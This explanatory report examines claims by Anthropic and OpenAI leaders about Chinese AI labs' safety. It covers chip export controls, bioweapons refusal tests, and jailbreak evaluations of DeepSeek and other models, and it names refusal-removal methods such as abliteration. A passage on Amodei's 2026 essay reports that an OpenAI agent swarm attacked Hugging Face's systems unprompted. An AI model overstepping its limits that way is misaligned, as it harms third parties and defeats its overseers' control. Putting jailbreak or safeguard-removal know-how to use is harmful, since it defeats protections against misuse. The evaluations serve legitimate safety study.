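# What Western AI lab leaders say about the safety of Chinese AI labs

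## DeepSeek R1 and Amodei's argument for chip export controls

Since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, executives of American AI companies have told the public and the US government that Chinese models lack the safeguards of American ones. The best-known statement came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, who said that DeepSeek did worse than almost any other model his company had tested at withholding bioweapons information. He said this while urging Washington to restrict chip sales to China, and critics suspect commercial motives.

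The debate mixes three questions: whether Chinese models refuse dangerous requests, whether Chinese labs neglect safety more generally, and whether either failing would justify restricting chips. Answering one does not settle the others. A lab might do a poor job of training its models to refuse such requests but still test them carefully for other dangers, and a government might have reasons to withhold chips from a rival country even if that country's labs were as careful as any others.

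### The companies, the terms and the chip rules

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from his hedge fund. The company released DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. R1 followed in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In the last week of that month, DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's App Store and US markets fell, NBC DFW reported. The share price of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell about 17%. DeepSeek released an updated version of R1, R1-0528, in May 2025.

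OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Both are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They keep their leading models on servers they control. R1, by contrast, is an open-weights model, so anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

Safeguards, or guardrails, are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. Testers often measure them by the refusal rate, the share of dangerous test requests that a model declines to answer. They may also use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. A capability evaluation measures what a model is able to do, whether or not it would refuse. Many labs publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when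 they find them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American labs have accused Chinese labs of distilling their models without permission.

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Gregory Allen told the House science committee in April 2025 that the controls of 7 October 2022 barred chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, a degraded version of its H100 that complied with the rules. The United States closed this loophole in October 2023. In January 2025, Nvidia could still sell a third chip, the H20, in China. The H20 is poorly suited to training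 models but good at running them once trained.

### The essay of January 2025

In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January 2025, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". Some observers drew the opposite conclusion, taking R1's apparent low cost as a sign that the controls had failed or no longer mattered.

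Amodei begins by arguing that spending more on training makes a model smoothly better across many tasks. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding problems, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Engineers also keep making training more efficient. If efficiency doubles, the 40% score costs $5 million. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency by a factor of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that costs were falling about fourfold a year.

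By Amodei's account, DeepSeek-V3 fits that trend. The company put V3's training cost at about $6 million. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. Ordinary progress over that period would make a model of equal quality three to four times cheaper. Amodei judged V3 to be weaker than the American models by a further factor of about two, so the trend would predict a model that cost one eighth as much. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a figure in his range, V3 cost a fifth as much, a smaller saving than the trend predicts. He concluded that DeepSeek had come close to US models "7-10 months older" for a good deal less money, but that the saving was far smaller than people had suggested.

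This is a competitor's estimate, and nobody outside Anthropic can check it closely because Amodei withheld the exact cost of Sonnet. Allen supported one part of it, telling the committee that DeepSeek's published figure covers only a final training run and leaves out the hundreds of experiments that came before.

R1 impressed Amodei less than V3. DeepSeek made R1 by adding a second stage of training to V3. This stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for correct ones. The stage was new and every company was still spending little on it, so for a short time several of them could produce good reasoning models. He expected this to end as spending on the second stage rose to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond.

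Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, companies spend as much as before or more to train smarter models, because smarter models are worth so much, so they don't buy fewer chips. He expected this to continue until someone built AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things", most likely in 2026-2027, which would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Several American companies would have that many chips, but it was unclear whether China would.

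If China got millions of chips, Amodei foresaw a "bipolar" world in which both it and the United States had the most powerful AI models. He doubted that the balance would last, since China could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses and already had a large industrial base. If China did not get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world, at least for a while, in which only the United States and its allies had these models. That temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help build better AI. Amodei wrote that well-enforced export controls were the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips, and were therefore the most important factor in which world resulted.

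Amodei's argument depends largely on whether controls can work at that scale. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion, and Amodei thought some of them had very likely been smuggled. He argued that this didn't mean the controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop a purchase of a few tens of thousands of chips, and that it is hard to hide $100 billion of trade, even if $1 billion can be hidden. He also wanted the H20 banned. He was more tentative about what a lead would achieve, writing only that the United States and its allies "might" take a lasting one.

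Amodei does not assess the safety of DeepSeek's models in the essay, either by testing what they refuse or by judging how the company guards against misuse. He does not regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and writes that in interviews they "seem like smart, curious researchers who just want to make useful technology". He objects that they answer to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights, behaved aggressively abroad, and would be harder to restrain if it matched the United States in AI. His argument for chip controls in this essay does not depend on how good DeepSeek's safeguards are.

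### A lead as time for safety

Safety came into the argument a week later, in the 5 February episode of *ChinaTalk*, a podcast on China and technology. Its host, Jordan Schneider (2025), asked Amodei how someone who had long worried about an AI race had come to favour export controls. Amodei also made his claim about bioweapons in this episode.

Amodei replied that the danger lay in a close race. If the two countries were nearly even, each would have good economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither could risk stopping. He therefore accepted the argument by opponents of American AI regulation that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down, calling it "absolutely correct".

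Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe and still be in front. A country can build such a lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei preferred to hold China back through chip export controls, because speeding up uses the time that careful work needs, but he said that the approach "may be futile".

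Amodei's argument is mostly about the safety of American systems. He raised the safety of Chinese systems in one remark, saying that in an even race Americans would have to worry "that what they build isn't safe" as well as about Chinese domination. This was a worry about the future, and he did not base the case for controls on it. His reasoning also has a gap, because chip controls may create a lead but do not require any American company to use it for safety. In February 2025 he said only that "maybe" the country could use it that way.

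Amodei saw little prospect of the United States and China agreeing to slow down together. Western companies can all be put under the same law, so each knows that its competitors must take the same precautions, but no authority can bind both countries in this way. He understood that American officials had tried to discuss AI safety with their Chinese counterparts and had met with little interest, though he had not taken part himself. He thought treaties might make things "10% safer", and he wanted the United States to seize that 10%. Anything more would require truly compelling evidence that AI endangered every country, and he told those who wanted a pause that producing such evidence should be their first task.

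Amodei did hope that safety methods would spread to China. Anthropic publishes research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and on constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. He said, "I'd be happy to have DeepSeek copy these methods". Sharing them is compatible with withholding chips, because a rival that adopts them becomes safer without gaining the computing power he wanted to deny it.

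### What changed in 2026

In January 2026, a year later, Amodei still considered the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", as he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the risks of powerful AI. If companies in democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries would simply keep going. The threat he described from China came from its government, an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance apparatus that might gain far stronger tools. He also repeated his earlier position on chips. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as writing that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the United States had no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" in the years that mattered most.

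By the autumn Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked, unprompted, the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. In February 2025 he had asked for compelling evidence of danger, and he now thought he had enough to justify slowing down, but not enough to trust China to slow down too.

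Amodei's plan has three steps. First, frontier labs would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, introduced the French translation as a change of direction but considered Anthropic's unilateral measures modest.

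The plan begins to fill the gap in the 2025 argument by describing how companies would use a lead. As Bauschard (2026) summarises it in *The Race to What?*, democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more, China may overtake them.

In the passage of the essay that Bauschard quotes, Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger because Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Alignment risks are the risks that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Even if the projects escaped these risks, he continued, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He had already made the military point in the January 2025 essay. His prediction about alignment is much firmer than the worry he had voiced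 to ChinaTalk, and in the quoted passage he names no lab and cites no test to support it. His contrast with American companies is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the quoted essay, where he reports that incidents similar to OpenAI's, though less severe, had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Amodei's timetable had also moved. In 2025 he had placed the critical period in 2026 or 2027, or 2030 at the latest. People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes the September essay as saying that his proposed measures against China would widen America's lead "over the next 3-5 years". He called this period, which runs to 2031, the window when AI matters most geopolitically.

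Amodei continued to support chip export controls after his change of mind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a White House agreement with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which was more cooperation than he had thought likely in 2025. He still held that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

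### The controls and the forecast in late 2026

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip export rules since Amodei's first essay. The Trump administration began requiring export licences for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed that summer to grant them. In December 2025 the president announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. Restrictions on advanced chips remained in 2026, as did disagreement over how strict they should be. In a policy paper that year, Anthropic asked for tighter controls and warned that looser ones would leave China competitive near the frontier. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) reports that in July Amodei said he opposed chip sales rather than open models.

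Amodei's forecast about hardware has held up well. He expected China's own chips to remain uncompetitive and the gap in computing power to grow. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. He credited the controls with a significant part of this lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* makes the bolder claim that without the controls, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Nobody can test that directly, but in May 2025 a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business called the shortage of chips and computing resources his "most severe" problem.

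The gap between the models has not widened in the same way. Amodei put it at 7 to 10 months in January 2025. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, put it at "several months or more", and Parrack in October put it at a few months of research and development. The estimates measure different things, so they cannot show that the gap has shrunk, but they give no sign of the long lead that Amodei hoped the controls would produce. In July 2026 the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above most American models. A joint report of 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found Chinese models to be near the frontier, and attributed much of the progress to capabilities extracted from American models. If the committee is right, chip controls leave Chinese labs another way to keep up.

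It is too early to say that Amodei's "unipolar" forecast has failed, because he tied it to AI that surpasses almost all humans at almost everything, and his dates for that run to the end of 2027. His idea of using part of a lead to work on safety already looks less workable. In 2025 he imagined using a quarter of a two-year lead, which is six months. A quarter of an eight-month lead is two months, and in September 2026 he was hoping that a slowdown would provide "even an extra year or two".

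Parrack thinks the United States can slow down anyway, because he sees computing power as its real advantage. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with nine times the computing power can run more of them, try more experiments at once and put more AI workers into its economy and, if need be, its military. On this view, a slowdown would reduce overall US speed only a little. It would also make the chip controls more important than they were in Amodei's original argument. Among the main objections to his case, Parrack lists that the controls could fail during a slowdown and that China might pool its computing power when the United States cannot.

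## Amodei's claim that DeepSeek did worst on a bioweapons test

In the ChinaTalk interview in February 2025, Amodei said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" on Anthropic's national security tests. He said these tests check whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and that DeepSeek's model produced it freely, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Near the end of the interview, Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously.

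Amodei offered this as advice, not as a reason for chip controls. He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He most wanted DeepSeek's engineers to work in the United States. Failing that, he hoped they would take some of these concerns seriously.

The tests Amodei described measure a model's capability, but the fault he reported was a lack of refusals. A listener could easily have concluded that DeepSeek's model knew more about bioweapons than any other. Amodei did not say that, and Anthropic's later results mostly suggest the opposite. He did not name the DeepSeek model, describe the method or give scores, so nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim.

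Amodei's phrase "no blocks whatsoever" was probably too strong as a general description of R1. Tech Monitor reported that R1 rejected a Wall Street Journal reporter's direct requests for harmful content, but simple jailbreaks got past its safeguards. ChatGPT refused similar prompts.

### The results Anthropic published

Anthropic (2025) named the model a month later, in a submission to the White House dated 6 March. It wrote that R1 had answered "most" of its questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. It added that DeepSeek did not demonstrate "direct national security-relevant capabilities", and instead called the progress of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this field concerning. Anthropic used the R1 result to argue that the government should be able to test new models quickly, whether foreign or domestic. It also asked for tighter chip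 controls, but did not cite the result in that part of the submission.

The first figures came in June 2025, when Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) reported a score out of 100 on a set of capability evaluations related to pandemic pathogens. He also reported a count of refusals on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization, all of which experts had rated as concerning.

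| Model | Release | Pathogen-related capability, out of 100 | Refusals on 24 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | about 17 | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 | not given |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 | 4 (17%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 | see below |

Clark gave refusal counts of 13 and 12 for "Claude 4 models" (54% and 50%), without naming the model behind each count.

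On most of Anthropic's other biodefense evaluations, R1-0528 scored about the same as or lower than a Claude model from October 2024. Clark reported one exception, the hardest questions from one evaluation of biological weaponization, where both companies' models beat human experts and the R1 models beat the newest Claude models. He did not explain this result or say how Anthropic scored refusals, which could have lowered Claude's score if they counted as wrong answers.

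Anthropic judged both R1 models to be about six months behind the American frontier at release, based on evaluations that covered hacking, AI training and biology. In one evaluation, Anthropic asked models to speed up the training of another AI model. R1-0528 achieved a median gain of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic also tested R1-0528 as an online content moderator and found a bias that matched known Chinese government restrictions.

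In his opening statement, Clark told the committee that systems from companies like DeepSeek "exhibit the same risks" as American ones but lack the interventions that reduce them. His own figures do not support the first claim for biology, since R1-0528 scored about a quarter as high as Sonnet 4. His written answers to the committee in September were more careful. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025) states that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", although they often complied with harmful requests.

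### What 24 questions can show

The difference in refusals is probably real. If R1-0528 and the Claude model with 12 refusals were equally likely to refuse, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 3% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test). That test treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. If both models faced the same 24 questions, as Clark's account suggests, a paired test would be more suitable, but it requires knowing which questions each model refused. The paired test would give about 0.8% if Claude refused all four questions that R1-0528 refused, and about 8% if the two models refused entirely different questions.

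The size of the difference is much less certain. With only 24 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate is about 7% to 36% for R1-0528 and about 31% to 69% for the Claude model. These intervals are also valid only if the questions are a fair sample of the dangerous questions people might ask, and Clark did not describe how Anthropic chose them.

Claude refused less often than the public comparison implied. The two Claude models answered 11 and 12 of the questions, while R1-0528 answered 20. Clark described a 50% refusal rate as the expected threshold for such content, which one Claude model met exactly and the other barely exceeded. When Representative Haley Stevens later sent him written questions, she assumed that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark repeated the refusal counts of 13 and 12 in his reply but did not correct her.

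The refusal counts may understate the protection on one of Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes separate filters that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of dangerous information. In September 2025, Anthropic applied these filters only to the Claude Opus 4 family. Clark did not say whether the filters were running during the test. If they were off, a customer using Opus 4 would have faced more obstacles than the refusal count suggests.

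### Refusal, capability and uplift

A refusal rate depends on what the testers ask, how they word it and what they count as a refusal, so rates from different tests are hard to compare. A refusal rate also does not measure whether the answers are correct or useful. For that reason, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, distinguishes compliance from uplift. Compliance means the model does what a harmful request asks. Uplift is what the model provides beyond what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources. A model that answered every dangerous question wrongly would have a refusal rate of zero but give no uplift.

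Anthropic's figures show why refusal and capability should be assessed separately. R1-0528 answered more of the dangerous questions, but Claude Sonnet 4 had far more of the relevant capability, so without safeguards it would have been the more dangerous of the two. Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards in a controlled trial that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for a hypothetical attack. Some had only the internet, and others had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported that people with Claude 4 models, particularly Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

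Someone with a written plan is still far from having a weapon. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial, with eight participants and basic biology procedures, and found no evidence that Claude helped, but it considered the trial too small to settle the question. Nobody has published a comparable trial of R1, but R1's low capability scores are consistent with Amodei's remark that the models of early 2025 were not yet dangerous in this way.

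Refusals also protect less when a model has open weights. A model learns to refuse during training, and anyone who has the weights can train it further on examples in which it answers. Another technique, abliteration, finds the internal pattern that produces refusals and removes it. Neither requires the maker's permission, and people without the skill to do this can download a copy that someone else has modified. The maker cannot recall copies already downloaded. Claude's users cannot modify it in these ways because they do not have its weights.

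This applies to every open-weights model, including American ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Built-in refusals can still stop casual users and people who use the model through a hosted service. But when a user is determined, an open model's capability is a better guide to the danger than its refusal rate.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek in 2025

A former State Department official who led its AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that the US government's CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up inside the government. Researchers in China also raised concerns. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), who work for the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom, wrote in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* that DeepSeek's models had "significant safety deficiencies". They cited an American jailbreak test by Cisco, so their statement is not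 fully independent of the American evidence.

CAISI published a full evaluation on 30 September 2025 that compared R1, R1-0528 and the later DeepSeek V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports from the same evaluation that, with public jailbreaks, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers on subjects such as phishing and malware in 95% to 100% of tests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models.

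This gap is far wider than the one Anthropic found, but the two tests measured different things. Anthropic counted refusals of dangerous biology questions and did not mention jailbreaks, while CAISI measured how well refusals held up against jailbreaks. CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but not that they were absent, since a model without safeguards would not need a jailbreak. The published figures are also not specific to biology.

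CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and did the evaluation under President Trump's AI Action Plan. The commerce secretary used the results to declare that "American AI dominates". The possible political motive is a reason to examine the evaluation's design closely, but it could hardly explain a gap between 94% and 8%.

DeepSeek published its own safety tests the same month, in a paper on R1 in *Nature*. It judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and acknowledged that indirect prompts could lead the model to produce dangerous content. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reports that the study described R1 and Qwen2.5, another Chinese open model, as particularly vulnerable because users can remove their safety controls. In the paper, which Liang oversaw, DeepSeek accepted that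 open release "introduces potential risks of misuse".

DeepSeek agreed with its critics about jailbreaks but did not accept that its model was exceptionally unsafe. Open Source For You's *R1 And Qwen2.5 Models Susceptible To Malicious Jailbreaks, Says DeepSeek* quotes the company advising developers who build on open models to adopt "comparable risk control measures". This advice suggests that DeepSeek relied partly on controls outside the model. CAISI's evaluation would have missed such controls because CAISI ran DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights rather than through the company's own service.

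### Whether the gap has narrowed

By 2026 DeepSeek's newest model reliably refused blunt requests, but its safeguards were no harder to break than before. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or terrorism, but its safeguards failed against adversarial prompts 98% to 100% of the time. They used DeepSeek's official service, so any controls the company ran there did not prevent these failures. They did not test an American model alongside it.

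In July 2026, CAISI compared GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Beijing company Z.ai, with other Chinese models and with American ones on biology. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but far more often than the American ones, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). It also appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The test measured whether models answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

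The comparison was realistic but uneven. CAISI tested the American models as the public receives them, with their makers' filters on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without such filters. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the difference between closed products and open models, regardless of country.

Comparing only open models removes much of that difference. The American company Reflection AI published such a comparison in November 2026 when it released its own open model, Beam. The company put each of 398 high-risk biology requests, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, to 13 open models three times. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 77.1% for a model called Muse Glimmer, 64.6% for Beam and 61.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The other models all had rates of 35.9% or lower. They included all eight Chinese models,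 among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and three versions of DeepSeek V4, as well as Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American company Nvidia.

Reflection AI competes with the Chinese labs and had an interest in Beam doing well. Its results still show that an open model can refuse most dangerous biology requests, so openness does not explain the Chinese models' low refusal rates. The stronger safeguards also seem to interfere little with ordinary use, because every model answered at least 97% of 144 separate, harmless biology questions. Nemotron, an American model, also scored low, so the results do not divide simply by country.

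DeepSeek V4 Pro refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test and at most 35.9% in Reflection AI's. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. FAR.AI used plainly harmful requests, while 149 of SecureBio's 398 questions concern legitimate research that somebody could exploit. A model may refuse an obviously harmful request but answer a dangerous question that looks like ordinary science. The two teams may also have accessed the model in different ways.

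Kimi K3 has had more official scrutiny for hacking than for biology. According to Just Security, it was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from Britain's AI Security Institute. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber capabilities. The model helped develop software exploits and carry out offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 behaved similarly in CAISI's test. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten exploit-development tasks.

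This evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed for blunt requests but remains wide for sensitive biology questions. DeepSeek's resistance to jailbreaks has not visibly improved since 2025. None of the later tests repeats Anthropic's 24 questions, so nobody can give a single figure for the change.

Weak safeguards matter more now than they did for R1 because the models have become more capable. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated that Chinese models trail the American frontier by roughly eight months. In Reflection AI's tests, all 13 open models beat the human expert reference score of 31% on practical questions about dangerous human pathogens. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each scored 60%.

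It is much less clear whether that knowledge would help a novice. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus. Ten used Kimi K3 and ten used Beam. Eight of the Kimi users and nine of the Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection AI concluded that neither model materially helps novices, but the trial was too small to establish this and had no group working without AI for comparison.

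## OpenAI's claims about Chinese models and their safeguards

OpenAI's warning to Washington raised a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's. On 13 March 2025, a week after Anthropic's submission, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, sent the White House a letter that discussed DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state, its users' privacy and how readily its models help with crime. Both companies were responding to a government request for ideas for an AI Action Plan. Google, whose AI lab Demis Hassabis runs, also responded but did not mention DeepSeek, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

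Lehane described R1's abilities as "at best on par with several US models", but he treated its release as a sign of how close the competition with China had become.

### State control, compulsion and user data

Lehane called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Its model weights are free to download, but he cited no evidence of subsidy or control, and DeepSeek's original money came from Liang's hedge fund. The Chinese government did take an early interest in the company. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that by January 2025 Premier Li Qiang had invited Liang to comment on a draft of the government's annual work report. It also mentions a new $8.2 billion state AI fund, but not that DeepSeek received any of it.

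Most of the later evidence concerns the military. The House Select Committee on China (2026) called DeepSeek "CCP-backed" when it announced a letter about the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek's models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites the Jamestown Foundation, which documented dozens of army contracts for systems built on those models. A contractor can build on open weights without DeepSeek's help or knowledge, so the contracts do not establish state control. US officials have gone further, saying that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. If they are right, the company cooperates with the state, which is serious but does not mean that the state runs it.

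Lehane also warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and compared the company to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. He gave no example of the party doing this. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the party-state tolerates no independent centres of power and treats AI as a tool of statecraft. This gives reason to expect that DeepSeek would obey such an order, but doesn't show that it has received one.

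There is better evidence that Chinese political limits shape what the models will discuss, though such censorship is very different from sabotage. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to use them to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

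Lehane's claim about user data is the best supported of the three, at least for DeepSeek's own app. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, would struggle to refuse a demand for data. At a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on China (2025), Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi said the committee's investigation had found that DeepSeek was sending Americans' data "straight into the hands of the CCP". Lehane also said that DeepSeek uses the data to train better systems for the party, but he gave no source.

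Lehane did not distinguish between ways of using the model, though the risk depends on them. DeepSeek receives the text people type into its app, but not what they enter into a copy running on their own machines. Customers of an American cloud service that hosts the model share data with that service instead. Running a copy locally does less to remove the risk of manipulation. DeepSeek cannot alter a copy on somebody else's machine, but any harmful behaviour it had trained into the weights would come with the download.

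### Cisco's jailbreak test

Lehane also wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to break the law, giving identity fraud and intellectual property theft as examples. As evidence, he linked to a jailbreak test by Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania.

The team drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours in seven categories, and ran an automatic jailbreaking algorithm on each model. They set the models to temperature 0 to make answers as repeatable as possible. Software detected refusals, and people helped to verify the jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the share of the 50 prompts for which the algorithm found a working jailbreak. The assessment cost less than $50.

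R1 failed on all 50 prompts. Fortune (2025) lists misinformation, chemical recipes and instructions for cybercrime among R1's answers. SecurityWeek gives failure rates of 26% for OpenAI's o1 and 36% to 96% for the other models. The figure for Llama comes from TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*, and the one for Claude from Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*. TechRadar garbles the name of the model with the 86% rate, but readers' comments under Cisco's post suggest it was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Gemini figure is the least certain because it comes from Coding Mall, a website that gets Claude's rate wrong.

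| Model | Company | Weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | open | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | open | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | closed | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | closed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | closed | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | closed | 26% |

R1 did worst, so the test supports Lehane's comparison up to a point. But GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, failed on 43 of the 50 prompts. OpenAI's two models differed by 60 percentage points, while GPT-4o and R1 differed by 14. The 14-point gap is probably real, since two equally vulnerable models would differ by that much only about 2% of the time. R1 and Llama, an American open-weights model, differed by only two prompts, which could easily be chance. Lehane's letter gave no figures, so its readers would not have known how badly GPT-4o had done.

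"Willingly" is also the wrong word, because Cisco measured how well models resist jailbreaks, not how often they comply with direct requests. Cisco's post does not mention identity fraud or intellectual property theft, and it does not support Lehane's explanation that R1's answers reflect the party's view of violations of American intellectual property "as a feature, not a flaw".

Cisco sells security products for AI, and the post recommends that businesses buy outside guardrails. *Assessing the Security of 4 Popular AI Reasoning Models*, by another vendor, Protect AI, rated R1 high risk, Alibaba's Qwen3 medium, and OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low, which suggests that Chinese models differ in risk. CAISI's larger evaluation in September 2025 is firmer evidence that DeepSeek's safeguards were weaker than American ones. American safeguards have limits too, since *Proprietary Problems*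 (Conley and Chang, 2026), another Cisco report, found that leading closed models also fail under repeated attack.

### What the letter asked for

Lehane's proposals on exports started from the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers by their access to American AI technology. He wanted more countries in the top tier and no caps on the computing power they could buy. In return, security requirements for their data centres could include a ban on Chinese equipment and on only those Chinese models that violate users' privacy and create security risks. China would remain in the bottom tier under strict chip controls, which Lehane suggested could expand to cover the advanced chips needed for reinforcement learning and for running models on a large scale.

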